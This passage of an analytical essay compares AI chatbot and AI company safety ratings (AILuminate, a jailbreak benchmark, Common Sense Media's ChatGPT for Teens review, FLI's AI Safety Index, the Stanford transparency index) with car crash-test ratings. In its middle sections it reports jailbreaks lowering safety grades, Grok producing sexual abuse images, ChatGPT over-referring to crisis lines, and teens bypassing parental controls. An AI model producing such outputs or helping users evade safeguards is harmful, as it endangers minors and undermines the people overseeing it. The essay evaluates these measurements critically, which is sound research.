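Suppose, with invented rates, that the judge catches 95 percent of real violations and wrongly flags 4 percent of harmless responses. If v is the true share of violations, then

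measured score = 0.95 × v + 0.04 × (1 − v)

False alarms push grades toward the middle of the scale. A reference model with a true rate of 6 percent measures 9.5 percent. A chatbot with a true rate of 1 percent, a sixth of the reference, measures 4.9 percent. That is 0.52 times the reference's measured rate, so the chatbot is graded Good when it should be graded Very Good. A chatbot with a true rate of 18 percent, three times the reference, measures 20.4 percent and is graded Fair when it should be graded Poor.

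These error rates also make the top grade unattainable, because a perfectly safe chatbot would score 4 percent, forty times the limit for Excellent. The neck curve in the US star formula has the same flaw. The real effect on chatbot grades is probably smaller, because a judge is more likely to misread a borderline answer than a flat refusal.

### The published grades and the ageing baseline

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists 15 systems tested in English, none of them graded Excellent. Four are Very Good, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2 9b, a small open model from Google. Eight are Good, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Mistral Large and the same company's smaller Ministral 8B are Fair when tested on their own and Good with a filter on their output, so each has two grades, like the European cars rated with and without a safety pack. OLMo, an older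 open model that MLCommons included as a control, is Poor.

The systems in this table date from 2024. MLCommons still offers version 1.0 as its current safety benchmark, in English and French, with Chinese and Hindi in development. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* counts 109 models tested across the AILuminate family, but the English safety table doesn't name the newer chatbots a company might want to compare.

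MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives newer results for 39 unnamed systems. It tested each with plain hazardous prompts and then with the same kind of prompt wrapped in a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safety training. On the plain prompts, no system was graded Excellent and three were graded Very Good. With jailbreaks, none was graded above Good. Grades fell for 35 of the 39 systems, by one level for 29 and by two for the other six. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summarises these results as a drop in safety performance across all the models tested. This is consistent with the four unchanged grades, since a score can fall considerably without changing the grade.

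The grade bands are wide. The scale published with these results sets the cut-offs at 0.1, 7.7, 23.1 and 46.3 percent, which implies a reference score of about 15.4 percent. A system graded Good in this release could violate the rules in more than a fifth of its responses, by the judge's count. A system at 7.6 percent would get the same Very Good grade as one at 0.2 percent.

US stars are also relative to a baseline, but NHTSA keeps its baseline fixed, so a star means the same thing in any later year. MLCommons expects its reference to improve as small open models do. The chatbot that scored 14 percent is Good against a reference of 10 percent. If the best small models improve to 4 percent, its ratio becomes 3.5 and it is Poor, although its behavior hasn't changed. A buyer can't compare a Good from one year with a Good from another without knowing which reference each rating used.

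Keeping the 2024 reference while chatbots improved would cause a different problem, because most of them would move up to Very Good and buyers would learn little from the grade. MLCommons requires companies that quote results from a withdrawn version to call them obsolete, but this only helps once there is a new version. Excellent is the only grade with a fixed limit, and no chatbot has reached it.

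NHTSA's baseline is the chance of injury in a particular crash, while the AILuminate reference is the share of bad answers to invented requests. Ghosh and colleagues state that they did not develop the hazard categories to assess the risk of actual harm.

### How Common Sense Media reaches a risk level

MLCommons suspected that ordinary raters would miss some dangerous answers about suicide, so it commissioned Brainstorm, a mental-health laboratory at Stanford's medical school, to have psychiatrists review the answers. Brainstorm also worked with Common Sense Media to assess ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as sources of mental-health support for teenagers. Common Sense Media (2025) concluded that November that such chatbots were fundamentally unsafe for that purpose. *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) reports another project with Brainstorm, which covered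 more than 3,100 exchanges with five AI therapy apps. Common Sense Media published the report on behalf of the new Youth AI Safety Institute, which now produces the ratings.

The five risk levels run from Minimal to Unacceptable. The institute rates a product on each of eight principles but does not average the ratings. It considers how severe each documented harm would be and how likely it is. Five harms, including facilitating suicide and reinforcing delusions, are "Red Lines". In each of these areas, the product must point to outside help at least 95 percent of the time when a prompt calls for it. Falling short in any area makes the product Unacceptable on the safety principle. This rule works like Euro NCAP's capping limits.

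Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (October 2026) is a full-length example of the method. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced on 18 August, is a set of instructions, filters and interface features that ChatGPT switches on for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to people aged 13 to 17. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set study hours and receive alerts about dangerous conversations.

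The institute had already tested ChatGPT on teen accounts between 13 July and 17 August. From 25 August to 28 September it ran the same prompts on accounts with the new features. The two rounds used more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each. Testers left the default settings on. They gave an age between 13 and 17 when they opened most of the accounts, and 19 for a few.

### Crisis referrals before and after the launch

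The mental-health part had 390 different prompts. Before the tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of them called for a crisis resource. Testers then recorded whether each response named a hotline, a particular kind of professional or a general medical resource, and whether it encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult. On 13-year-olds' accounts linked to a parent, the share of the 201 responses that named a hotline fell from 33 percent before the launch to 23 percent after it. The change varied a great deal by topic:

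| Topic | Named a hotline before launch | After launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

Resources other than hotlines also counted. The share of responses naming a professional fell from 68 to 58 percent, but the share giving any kind of resource fell only from 77 to 74 percent, and the share bringing in a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 percent. ChatGPT therefore failed to give a resource in 26 percent of the cases that needed one, compared with 23 percent before.

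The smaller of these changes may be noise. If the 201 responses were independent, the standard error of a difference between the two rounds would be about 4 to 4.5 percentage points. The 10-point fall in hotlines is a little more than twice that, and the 3-point fall in resources of any kind is well within it. Many prompts deal with the same few conditions, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. In both rounds, the shortfall against the 95 percent threshold is far too big to be chance.

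The test also cannot show that the teen features caused the change. The institute ran the two rounds one after the other, and it notes that OpenAI may have altered the underlying model between July and late September. Testing both versions at the same time would have given a clearer comparison, but outsiders cannot keep the old ChatGPT running. The institute did not calculate how often its raters agreed.

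The answers also became about half as long and harder to read, going from roughly an eighth-grade level to a tenth-grade one. Before the launch, virtually all answers to the crisis prompts contained a question, often about whether the user was in immediate danger. Afterwards, 13 percent did. The clinicians still found much of the advice sound, and in places better than in July. ChatGPT refused to name a minimum number of calories to someone restricting food, and told a user with a fluttering heartbeat after purging to tell her mother and see a doctor. It generally did not provide methods of self-harm.

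Under AILuminate's rule for suicide and self-harm, most of these answers would count as safe. The rule covers whether a chatbot helps someone do harm, while the institute also checks whether it refers a person in trouble to someone who can help. The institute's standard is closer to what a parent cares about, but applying it takes more clinical judgement. A chatbot can also refer people too often. The psychiatrists thought that none of 30 prompts about ADHD needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT offered one 27 times.

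Some of the other tests need hardly any judgement, and anybody could repeat them. Study Hours are supposed to start new chats in a tutoring mode by adding "@study" to the teenager's message, but deleting the tag brings back ordinary ChatGPT. In 80 runs with the tutoring mode off, ChatGPT showed a reminder to study 91 percent of the time but did the homework every time, compared with about 80 percent of the time before the launch. Teenagers can get around Quiet Hours, when the app is meant to be shut, by changing the device's time zone. OpenAI says it can estimate age from how someone uses ChatGPT, but the accounts registered to 19-year-olds stayed in adult mode through about 1,000 prompts over seven days, even after testers said they were 13 and in middle school.

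The institute rated ChatGPT an Unacceptable Risk for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it for now. The ratings on the eight principles were less uniform:

| Principle | Risk |
| --- | --- |
| Keep kids and teens safe | Unacceptable |
| Put people first | Unacceptable |
| Be effective | High |
| Support human connection | High |
| Use data responsibly | High |
| Be transparent and accountable | High |
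| Prioritise fairness | Moderate |
| Be trustworthy | Moderate |

Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT High Risk in October 2025, but parents can't tell from that rating and the new one whether ChatGPT got worse. A separate November 2025 rating for mental-health support was already Unacceptable. The new assessment combines the two earlier test plans and adds harder tests. Common Sense Media says that the old and new assessments don't measure change over time. Only the test rounds before and after the launch used the same prompts.

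### The missing parental alerts

OpenAI's alerts are meant to tell a linked parent when a conversation suggests a serious risk. To find out what triggers them, the institute opened more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linked each to a parent account before the first message. Testers played four teenagers: one suicidal, one self-harming, one restricting food and one purging. Each conversation ran for a fixed time, from under five minutes to 45 minutes, and two of the teenagers talked for an hour. No parent account received an alert, although all the teenagers were explicit from the first few exchanges.

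The wider testing produced four alerts, two before the launch and two after. The first two arrived three hours and three days after the first disclosure of a crisis. The later two, one about self-harm and one about eating, came within an hour of testing on those topics. All four came from accounts that testers had used to send crisis prompts for weeks. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history, so a teenager's first disclosure, however grave, may not trigger one.

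OpenAI saw a draft before publication and objected that alerts can't be sent until a parent and teenager have been linked for about three hours. It then added this to a help article. The institute rechecked its accounts, found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its findings. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that OpenAI also mentioned a technical issue that may have delayed messages, and notes that the OpenAI Foundation helps fund the institute. OpenAI had told Engadget at the launch that employees review all flagged content and aim to notify parents within an hour.

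In Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, OpenAI says much of the testing may have happened before parental controls were fully active. The institute replies that it had confirmed with OpenAI beforehand that the teen features were fully launched. This does not answer OpenAI's objection, because a feature can be live for the public and still take three hours to start working on a newly linked account. IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) quotes the institute's director, Tom Siegel, as saying the product was "launched hastily" and falls short of OpenAI's own claims.

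The accounts linked for less than three hours show that a parent who links accounts in the evening may get no alerts until late that night, which OpenAI's help article had not made clear. They can't show whether alerts work on an established account. The evidence of a fault comes from the accounts linked for longer, but the institute hasn't said how many there were. Ten that produced no alerts would be strong evidence, while two would be weak evidence.

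The institute's explanation is also uncertain. The accounts that produced alerts had longer histories, but they had also been linked for longer, and the ones whose alerts the institute shows were on a paid plan, while the new accounts were free. Any of these differences could be the reason. Eating-disorder alerts did not go live until 10 September, so a conversation about food on a new account before that date could not have triggered one, whatever the account's history. After the launch, 251 prompts on one account called for a crisis resource, but OpenAI never promised an alert for each, so the four alerts can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

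NHTSA publishes the speed, barrier, dummies and seating positions before each NCAP test, and carmakers can run the same crash themselves. A carmaker that dislikes its score therefore can't argue that the crash was at the wrong speed. In this case, OpenAI's public instructions left out the condition that mattered, so the institute could not have fixed it in advance and learned of it only when it shared its draft. To settle the matter, a tester would need to publish when each account was linked, when it sent its first message and which plan it was on. Some accounts could then wait a day before the first disclosure, and others could build up a month of chats about homework. If the second group triggered no alerts either, a parent would have good reason to distrust the alerts.

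## How AI companies are graded

Some organisations grade the companies that make AI instead of the chatbots they sell. They look at how a company tests its models before release, whether its employees can safely report dangers, and which laws it lobbies against. Under NCAP, NHTSA rates cars rather than their manufacturers, so a car's stars don't depend on the size of the manufacturer's safety department or on its chief executive's public statements.

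There are reasons to grade AI companies rather than their models. Companies replace their models every few months, so a grade for one model soon goes out of date, while a company's practices carry over to the next. Some of the harms that most worry the graders, such as losing control of a system more capable than people, haven't happened, so testers can't count them. But good procedures are only indirect evidence of a safe product, since a carmaker with an excellent safety committee could still build a car that collapses in a 35 mph crash.

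### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has published four editions of a report card on AI companies since November 2024. The latest, the Summer 2026 edition of FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and grades nine companies. FLI chose them mainly by their standing on a public leaderboard of AI models on 11 April, and made sure to include at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but FLI kept it for one more edition.

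The evidence consists of 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Four sets of safety benchmarks, watermarking, past incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, measures, reduces and oversees risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
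| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions to the model, voluntary codes signed, lobbying |

Each indicator in this index is a sheet of facts about each company, with no score of its own. According to the sheet on bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws, Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new way of getting past all its safeguards on harmful biology questions. OpenAI offered $25,000 for something similar. xAI's programme excludes the behaviour of its models, and FLI found no public programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

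FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Most of it comes from public sources, namely research papers, policies, interviews, press investigations and the reports companies publish with new models. In April, FLI also sent each company 35 questions about topics such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. The other four did not, and it was xAI's first refusal since the index began.

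Answering this survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Another is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company can therefore get a lower grade for ignoring the survey or disagreeing with a policy proposal, whereas a car's star rating does not depend on its manufacturer's survey responses or policy views.

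### Seven reviewers and no fixed weights

Seven outside experts turned this evidence into grades. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in the domains closest to their own expertise. FLI set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could treat outside testing as decisive while another barely counted it.

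The grading sheets describe what each letter means. In risk assessment, an A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations with independent review, and no potential for serious harm. A C means partial assessments, little outside input and serious harms that are "mostly controlled". An F means no credible assessment and uncontrolled serious harm.

FLI's grade descriptions combine two questions, how well a company looks for danger and how much danger there is. No letter grade fits a company that does no testing but whose models are too weak to do serious harm. FLI calls the standards absolute, so in principle every company could earn an A. But what counts as "state-of-the-art" changes as the field advances, so the same evaluations could earn a lower grade in a later edition.

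FLI converts the reviewers' letter grades to numbers on the American university scale, with 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, 3.3 for a B+, 3.0 for a B and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
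| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
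| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The press coverage reflected what the index measures. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development. A crash test could never produce such a finding, because the finding concerns what companies say they will do and could be true even if no chatbot's behavior had changed.

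Current harms is the domain closest to a product test, since four of its nine indicators are benchmark results. Even so, the reviewers' judgement outweighed the benchmarks. Google DeepMind and xAI have the same average on three of the four sets (0.87, 0.77 and 0.57, where 1 is the best possible), and xAI did better on the fourth. But Google DeepMind got a C and xAI an F. The reviewers cited reports that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had produced sexual abuse images of children on a large scale and had been used to "nudify" people, including minors. Meta's new model had no benchmark results, and Meta got a D-. One reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety.

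I expect most parents would agree that such incidents matter more than a benchmark average. But reviewers' discretion also leads to uneven treatment of companies. Military use is an indicator for all nine companies, and most of them have sought defence work, yet FLI reports that the reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic.

The 0.87 scores for Google and xAI on HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark, aren't directly comparable. The benchmark averages five tests, but Google's 0.87 leaves one out. Google's model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is listed with 0.00 on a test of social bias. Its average is 0.70 with that zero and 0.87 without it. Leaving the zero out may have been sensible, because the test counts only exact matches and a model that answers in the wrong format can score nothing. But xAI's 0.87 includes its 0.63 on the same test, which lowers its average.

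The system under test is also hard to identify. The sheets for xAI describe Grok 4.1 under risk assessment, Grok 4.2 under protection against tampering and Grok 4.3 under benchmarks. This matters less when the grade is for a company, but it means that the F is not based on any single product.

### Why the letters and the scores disagree

A reader who averages Anthropic's six letters won't get the published score:

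(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 15.3 / 6 = 2.55

FLI gives 2.66. The same calculation produces scores below FLI's for all nine companies, by 0.06 for Google DeepMind and 0.31 for Z.ai. If FLI rounded each domain score to the nearest letter, the calculated scores should be too high for some companies.

The explanation is that FLI appears to round down. It calls the letter values "grade boundaries", and every overall grade fits a rule in which a company gets a letter only once its score reaches that letter's value. A domain score of 2.65 is then a C+, although it is much closer to the 2.7 of a B-. Each letter marks the bottom of a band, and Anthropic's six letters are compatible with a range of scores:

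| Domain | Letter | Lowest possible score | Score must be below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | C+ | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Current harms | B- | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Information sharing | B+ | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Average | | 2.55 | 2.90 |

The published 2.66 falls within this range, and the other eight scores fall within theirs. FLI must have averaged the unrounded domain scores, which is the better method, but it publishes only a letter grade for each domain.

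OpenAI's score of 2.28 is also rounded down, to a C, because it is 0.02 short of a C+. The full report gives the grade as C in the results table but C+ in the paragraph beside it. The C+ may come from rounding to the nearest grade, but that rule would have given Anthropic's 2.66 a B- and contradicted the report's claim that no company scored above a C+.

In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI scored 2.31, a C+. A drop of 0.03 therefore lowered its grade. If five reviewers graded each domain, one reviewer raising one grade by a single step, such as from C to C+, would raise the overall score by about 0.01, so two such changes would have kept OpenAI at a C+.

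FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out how much the reviewers disagreed. Suppose five reviewers grade a company in each domain, and their grades typically have a standard deviation of 0.7, or about two grade steps. The standard error would be 0.7/√5, or 0.31, for a domain and about 0.13 for the average of six. OpenAI's fall of 0.03 and Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud would then be too small to be meaningful, while the gap of 0.38 between Anthropic and OpenAI would be more believable. The real spread could be larger or smaller than my invented figure, and FLI could publish it without naming the reviewers.

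Unlike Euro NCAP, FLI also sets no minimum scores. If each company's overall grade were its lowest domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. Those are their grades for existential safety, which is every company's lowest-graded domain or tied for lowest.

Anthropic could currently reach a B- by gaining 0.24 points in any single domain. It could do that by publishing more about its products, without improving its plan for controlling very advanced systems, a plan one reviewer called "sensible but entirely inadequate".

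### Grading safety frameworks on their own

A safety framework is a company's published statement of which dangers it will watch for as its models become more capable, and what it will do when one appears. FLI borrows its four indicators for this domain from SaferAI, a non-profit that publishes its own ranking of companies' frameworks and last updated it in July 2026. The indicators cover how a company identifies risks, whether it turns them into measurable thresholds, what measures it takes, and who has the authority to act.

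SaferAI also gave FLI the evidence behind its own ranking, but FLI's reviewers did the scoring. Because the two schemes share much of their evidence, if they agree about a company, that is weaker confirmation than if two independent investigations agreed.

Only five of the nine companies have a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have none, but each got a D- because the reviewers gave some credit for signing general safety commitments and having dedicated safety teams. The reviewers complained that the published frameworks rarely use numerical thresholds, so an outsider can't tell which test result would trigger stronger safeguards. They also noted that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group.

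In 2024, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed a more structured way to grade these documents. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators to help graders apply them. Graders judge whether the framework would keep risks acceptably low if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders could tell. The paper suggests grading by survey, audit or the Delphi method, in which experts grade separately, read each other's reasons and then grade again. Audits would reveal the most because an auditor could look inside the company, while FLI's reviewers see only what a company discloses or journalists uncover.

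### What FLI can't check

FLI can't independently verify what companies say, so it assumes that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. NHTSA spot-checks what carmakers certify, but nobody similarly checks an AI company's claim that it monitors how its staff use an unreleased model.

FLI also finds it hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one, because companies control what they disclose. The reviewers had this problem when they assessed whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which all got an F for governance. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, and others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against employees, which could mean that the companies treat whistleblowers well or that nobody has spoken up.

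Some important practices are missing from the grades because there is almost no public evidence about them. The clearest case is how well a company protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. FLI looks instead at how the company assesses cybersecurity risks from its models, but a company could do that well and still protect its weights poorly. FLI also concedes that it may undervalue safety culture and that its benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate the harm AI is already doing.

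The most useful warning for a buyer, in eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), is that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. A school choosing between two chatbots would learn from the index which company has the better whistleblower policy, but not which chatbot is more likely to help a pupil hide an eating disorder.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

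If graders mostly see what companies disclose, they can grade disclosure alone. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2023) did this for ten developers of foundation models, large general-purpose models that others build products on. The team, mainly from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, wrote 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the developer discloses the size of its model, and gave one point for each yes.

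*The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al.) scores each company on its flagship model, for example GPT-4 for OpenAI and Llama 2 for Meta. The questions fall into three groups of 32 to 35. The first group is about what went into the model, including data, labour and computing power. The second is about the model itself, and the third is about its use and effects after release.

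This design avoids several problems with FLI's letter grades. Scores aren't rounded, and the team published its score and reasons for every question, so anyone can dispute a particular point. The team's paper, *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?*, reports that all ten developers responded and eight contested their scores before publication. The drawback is that the number of questions on a topic determines its weight, so a topic with three questions counts three times as much as a topic with one, regardless of their importance.

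### The dispute with open-model researchers

The harshest criticism of the index came within days of its launch, when Nathan Lambert and three co-authors published a long critique on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that releases its language models for anyone to download. They argued that the index's transparency scores actually measure how well a company documents a commercial product.

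The critics' main example was BLOOM-Z, which an international research collaboration built with openness as a central aim. Anyone can download the model, and its makers have no user accounts to monitor or suspend, so they can't know how many people it affects or in which industries. They still lost points for not disclosing this information. The critics counted more than ten questions that make no sense for a model released for research, so a project could answer every question that applied to it and still score below 90 out of 100.

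The critics also objected that, by their count, only three of the 100 points depend on releasing the model's weights and training data, which researchers need to check anything a developer claims. GPT-4 scored 48, although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it made the model, and the critics thought researchers would give it zero.

Some of the critics' complaints were about mistakes in the index. BLOOM-Z lost points for missing information about who owned the computers that trained it and which uses were prohibited, but the BLOOM-Z paper identifies the owner and the licence covers prohibited uses. By the critics' corrected count, BLOOM-Z should have scored 85.

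The critics acknowledged a stake in this, since they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had. They also conceded that openly released models scored higher than closed ones despite the alleged bias. I think they are right about the inapplicable questions, because a "no" from a company that hides its user numbers means something different from a "no" from a project that can't know them. They are less convincing when they treat everything outside research as irrelevant. Explaining how to appeal a closed account is also a kind of transparency, and people who lose their accounts have good reason to want it.

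In correspondence that EleutherAI quotes in part in an amended version of the critique, the index's team said that releasing weights earns points on six questions, including those on access to the model, version numbers and a log of changes. The critics said they regretted overlooking the point for full access to the model, but answered that OpenAI had earned the other five for GPT-4 without releasing anything. The team also offered to award points on user data to any developer that stated it did not store or sell such data. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything that somebody might accuse them of.

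The critics softened their case in other places after publishing the original version of *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023). In that version, their corrected score for BLOOM-Z was 87. They also wrote that adopting the index as regulation would be a textbook case of regulatory capture, where an industry gets the rules it wants, but later dropped that sentence.

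Both versions of the critique predict that the index will become "a mostly pay-to-win game", in which large firms hire staff to write documents that tick each box and small firms fall behind. The paper introducing the index had pointed out that a developer could score 82 just by copying its competitors' best practice on each question, and the critics saw this as a way to game the index.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) scored 14 developers on the same 100 questions and reports that they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions each during the process. For 2025, the team revised the questions and made several harder, so that a disclosure had to contain useful information to count, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This partly answers the complaint about empty paperwork, but it also means that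 the fall in the average score from 58 to about 41 is partly due to changes in the test.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) confirms half of the critics' prediction. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports and engaged more with the index scored considerably higher, and the team concluded that scores depend a good deal on companies' effort. But the biggest companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all finished in the middle of the 13 graded. AI21 Labs, a much smaller firm, raised its score from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025.

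The two indexes also score the open release of a model in opposite ways. The Stanford index gives a developer a point for access if anyone can download its model. FLI's index has an indicator for whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards, and the indicator's sheet records that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral released the full weights of their leading models with no protection against tampering.

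## What crash tests capture and what they miss

A crash rating helps a buyer only if people in better-rated cars are killed or seriously injured less often on real roads. Researchers call this predictive validity. They can't check it just by comparing death rates, because those depend heavily on who drives. A sports car popular with young men will have many fatal crashes however well it protects them.

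Among the first cars NHTSA crash-tested at 35 mph, between 1979 and 1981, models that met the legal limit on head injury had 207 driver deaths a year per million registered cars, and models that exceeded it had 217. But the rates for individual models ranged from 73 to 341 in the first group and from 89 to 459 in the second, so the difference of 10 between the groups means almost nothing.

### Head-on collisions

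In its appropriations act for fiscal year 1992, Congress told NHTSA to find out whether NCAP results predicted deaths and injuries. The agency's study, *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* (Kahane, 1994), limited the effect of differences in how people drive by studying cars that had hit each other. In a head-on collision, how carefully either person drove beforehand hardly affects which of them dies. That depends mostly on how well each car protects its driver, how much the car weighs and how fragile the driver is.

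Kahane searched the federal record of fatal crashes for collisions between two passenger cars of model years 1979 to 1991 in which both drivers wore belts and at least one died. In 396 of these collisions, NHTSA staff matched both cars to crash tests of the same or a nearly identical model. Formulas fitted to real crashes then predicted the number of deaths based on the cars' weights and the drivers' ages and sexes. These adjustments can be very large. If 20-year-old men in 3,000-pound cars collide with 50-year-old women in 2,500-pound cars, the formulas predict 10.8 times as many deaths among the women.

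Kahane could then ask whether cars with bad scores had more deaths than expected. One of his comparisons used chest acceleration, which NCAP measured at the time. In 125 collisions, one car had scored above 56 g in its test and the other had scored 56 g or less:

| Cars | Driver deaths | Deaths expected from weight, age and sex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 56 g | 80 | 68.2 |
| 56 g or less | 74 | 77.6 |

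The reduction in risk for drivers of the better cars is

1 − (74/80) / (77.6/68.2) = 0.19, or 19 percent

Kahane concludes that when two cars of equal weight collide, the driver of the car with a good composite score has on average a 20 to 25 percent lower risk of death than the driver of the car with a poor score. The difference in risk was 14 percent when cars were compared on head readings alone, 20 percent on thigh forces alone, and 26 percent on a composite of all the readings.

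This is probably a little generous. Kahane chose 56 g because it gave the largest difference in a sample of about 120 crashes, and he fitted the composite score's weights to the same deaths he used to test it. The chest result is also based on few deaths, with about 12 more than expected in the worse cars and 4 fewer in the better ones. But he divided the cars in many other ways and kept finding a statistically significant difference in the same direction, which would be unlikely if the scores were meaningless.

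The thigh result is odd, because leg injuries alone seldom kill anyone. Kahane partly explains it by suggesting that well-designed cars tend to score well on every reading, while badly designed ones fail on at least one, and it's hard to predict which. If so, the thigh reading predicts deaths partly because it reflects how well the whole car was designed. The study therefore supports using NCAP scores to compare groups of cars, but it is weaker evidence for the individual injury risk curves. Kahane also warned that an individual model with better readings would not necessarily be safer than one with worse readings.

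When a car from model years 1979 to 1982 collided with one from 1983 to 1991, the newer car's driver had a 22 percent lower adjusted risk of death. Over roughly the same period, the share of cars with a poor composite score fell from 49 to 9 percent. Kahane did not estimate how much of the improvement NCAP caused.

### The 70 percent figure for side ratings

*IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, by Teoh and Lund, which the insurers' institute published in 2011, reports the most impressive result in this research. Drivers of cars rated Good had a 70 percent lower risk of death than drivers of cars rated Poor. The comparison covers only crashes in which the driver's side was struck, and only models with standard side air bags for the head and torso. It adjusts for the driver's age and sex and for the vehicle's type and weight. Teoh and Lund also recalculated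 each rating without the dummy in the back seat, so the grades are not exactly the ones buyers saw.

They divided the number of drivers killed in such crashes from 2000 to 2009 by an estimate of how many drivers had been in one, which came from a national sample of police reports:

| Driver-only rating | Drivers killed | Deaths per 100,000 left-side crashes | Risk compared with Poor, after adjustment |
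| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 150 | 92 | 70% lower |
| Acceptable | 44 | 136 | 64% lower |
| Marginal | 99 | 190 | 49% lower |
| Poor | 64 | 347 | |

Most of the benefit comes from avoiding the bottom grades. The risk of death in a crash differs by only 16 percent between Good and Acceptable cars. With the ratings as published, drivers of Marginal cars died slightly less often per crash than drivers of Acceptable ones. The institute rated every vehicle it tested in 2010 Good, so by the time the study came out, a buyer would have had trouble finding two new models whose risk differed by 70 percent.

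Teoh and Lund, unlike Kahane, could not compare two drivers in the same crash. If people who buy cars rated Poor tend to have harder crashes, the method will make those cars look less safe than they are. Adjusting for age and sex removes some of this bias, but a reckless 40-year-old and a cautious one look the same in the data.

One of their results suggests that some bias remains. Per registered vehicle, cars with Good side ratings also had 65 percent fewer deaths in rear impacts than cars rated Poor, and 57 percent fewer in frontal crashes. Teoh and Lund attribute this to stronger passenger compartments, which help in any crash. That is believable for frontal crashes, but stronger compartments alone seem unlikely to explain such a large difference in rear impacts. Good cars may also have had more careful owners, or other equipment such as electronic stability control. But adjusting for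 driver and vehicle factors only reduced the estimate from 76 to 70 percent, so any remaining bias would have to come from something those factors don't reflect.

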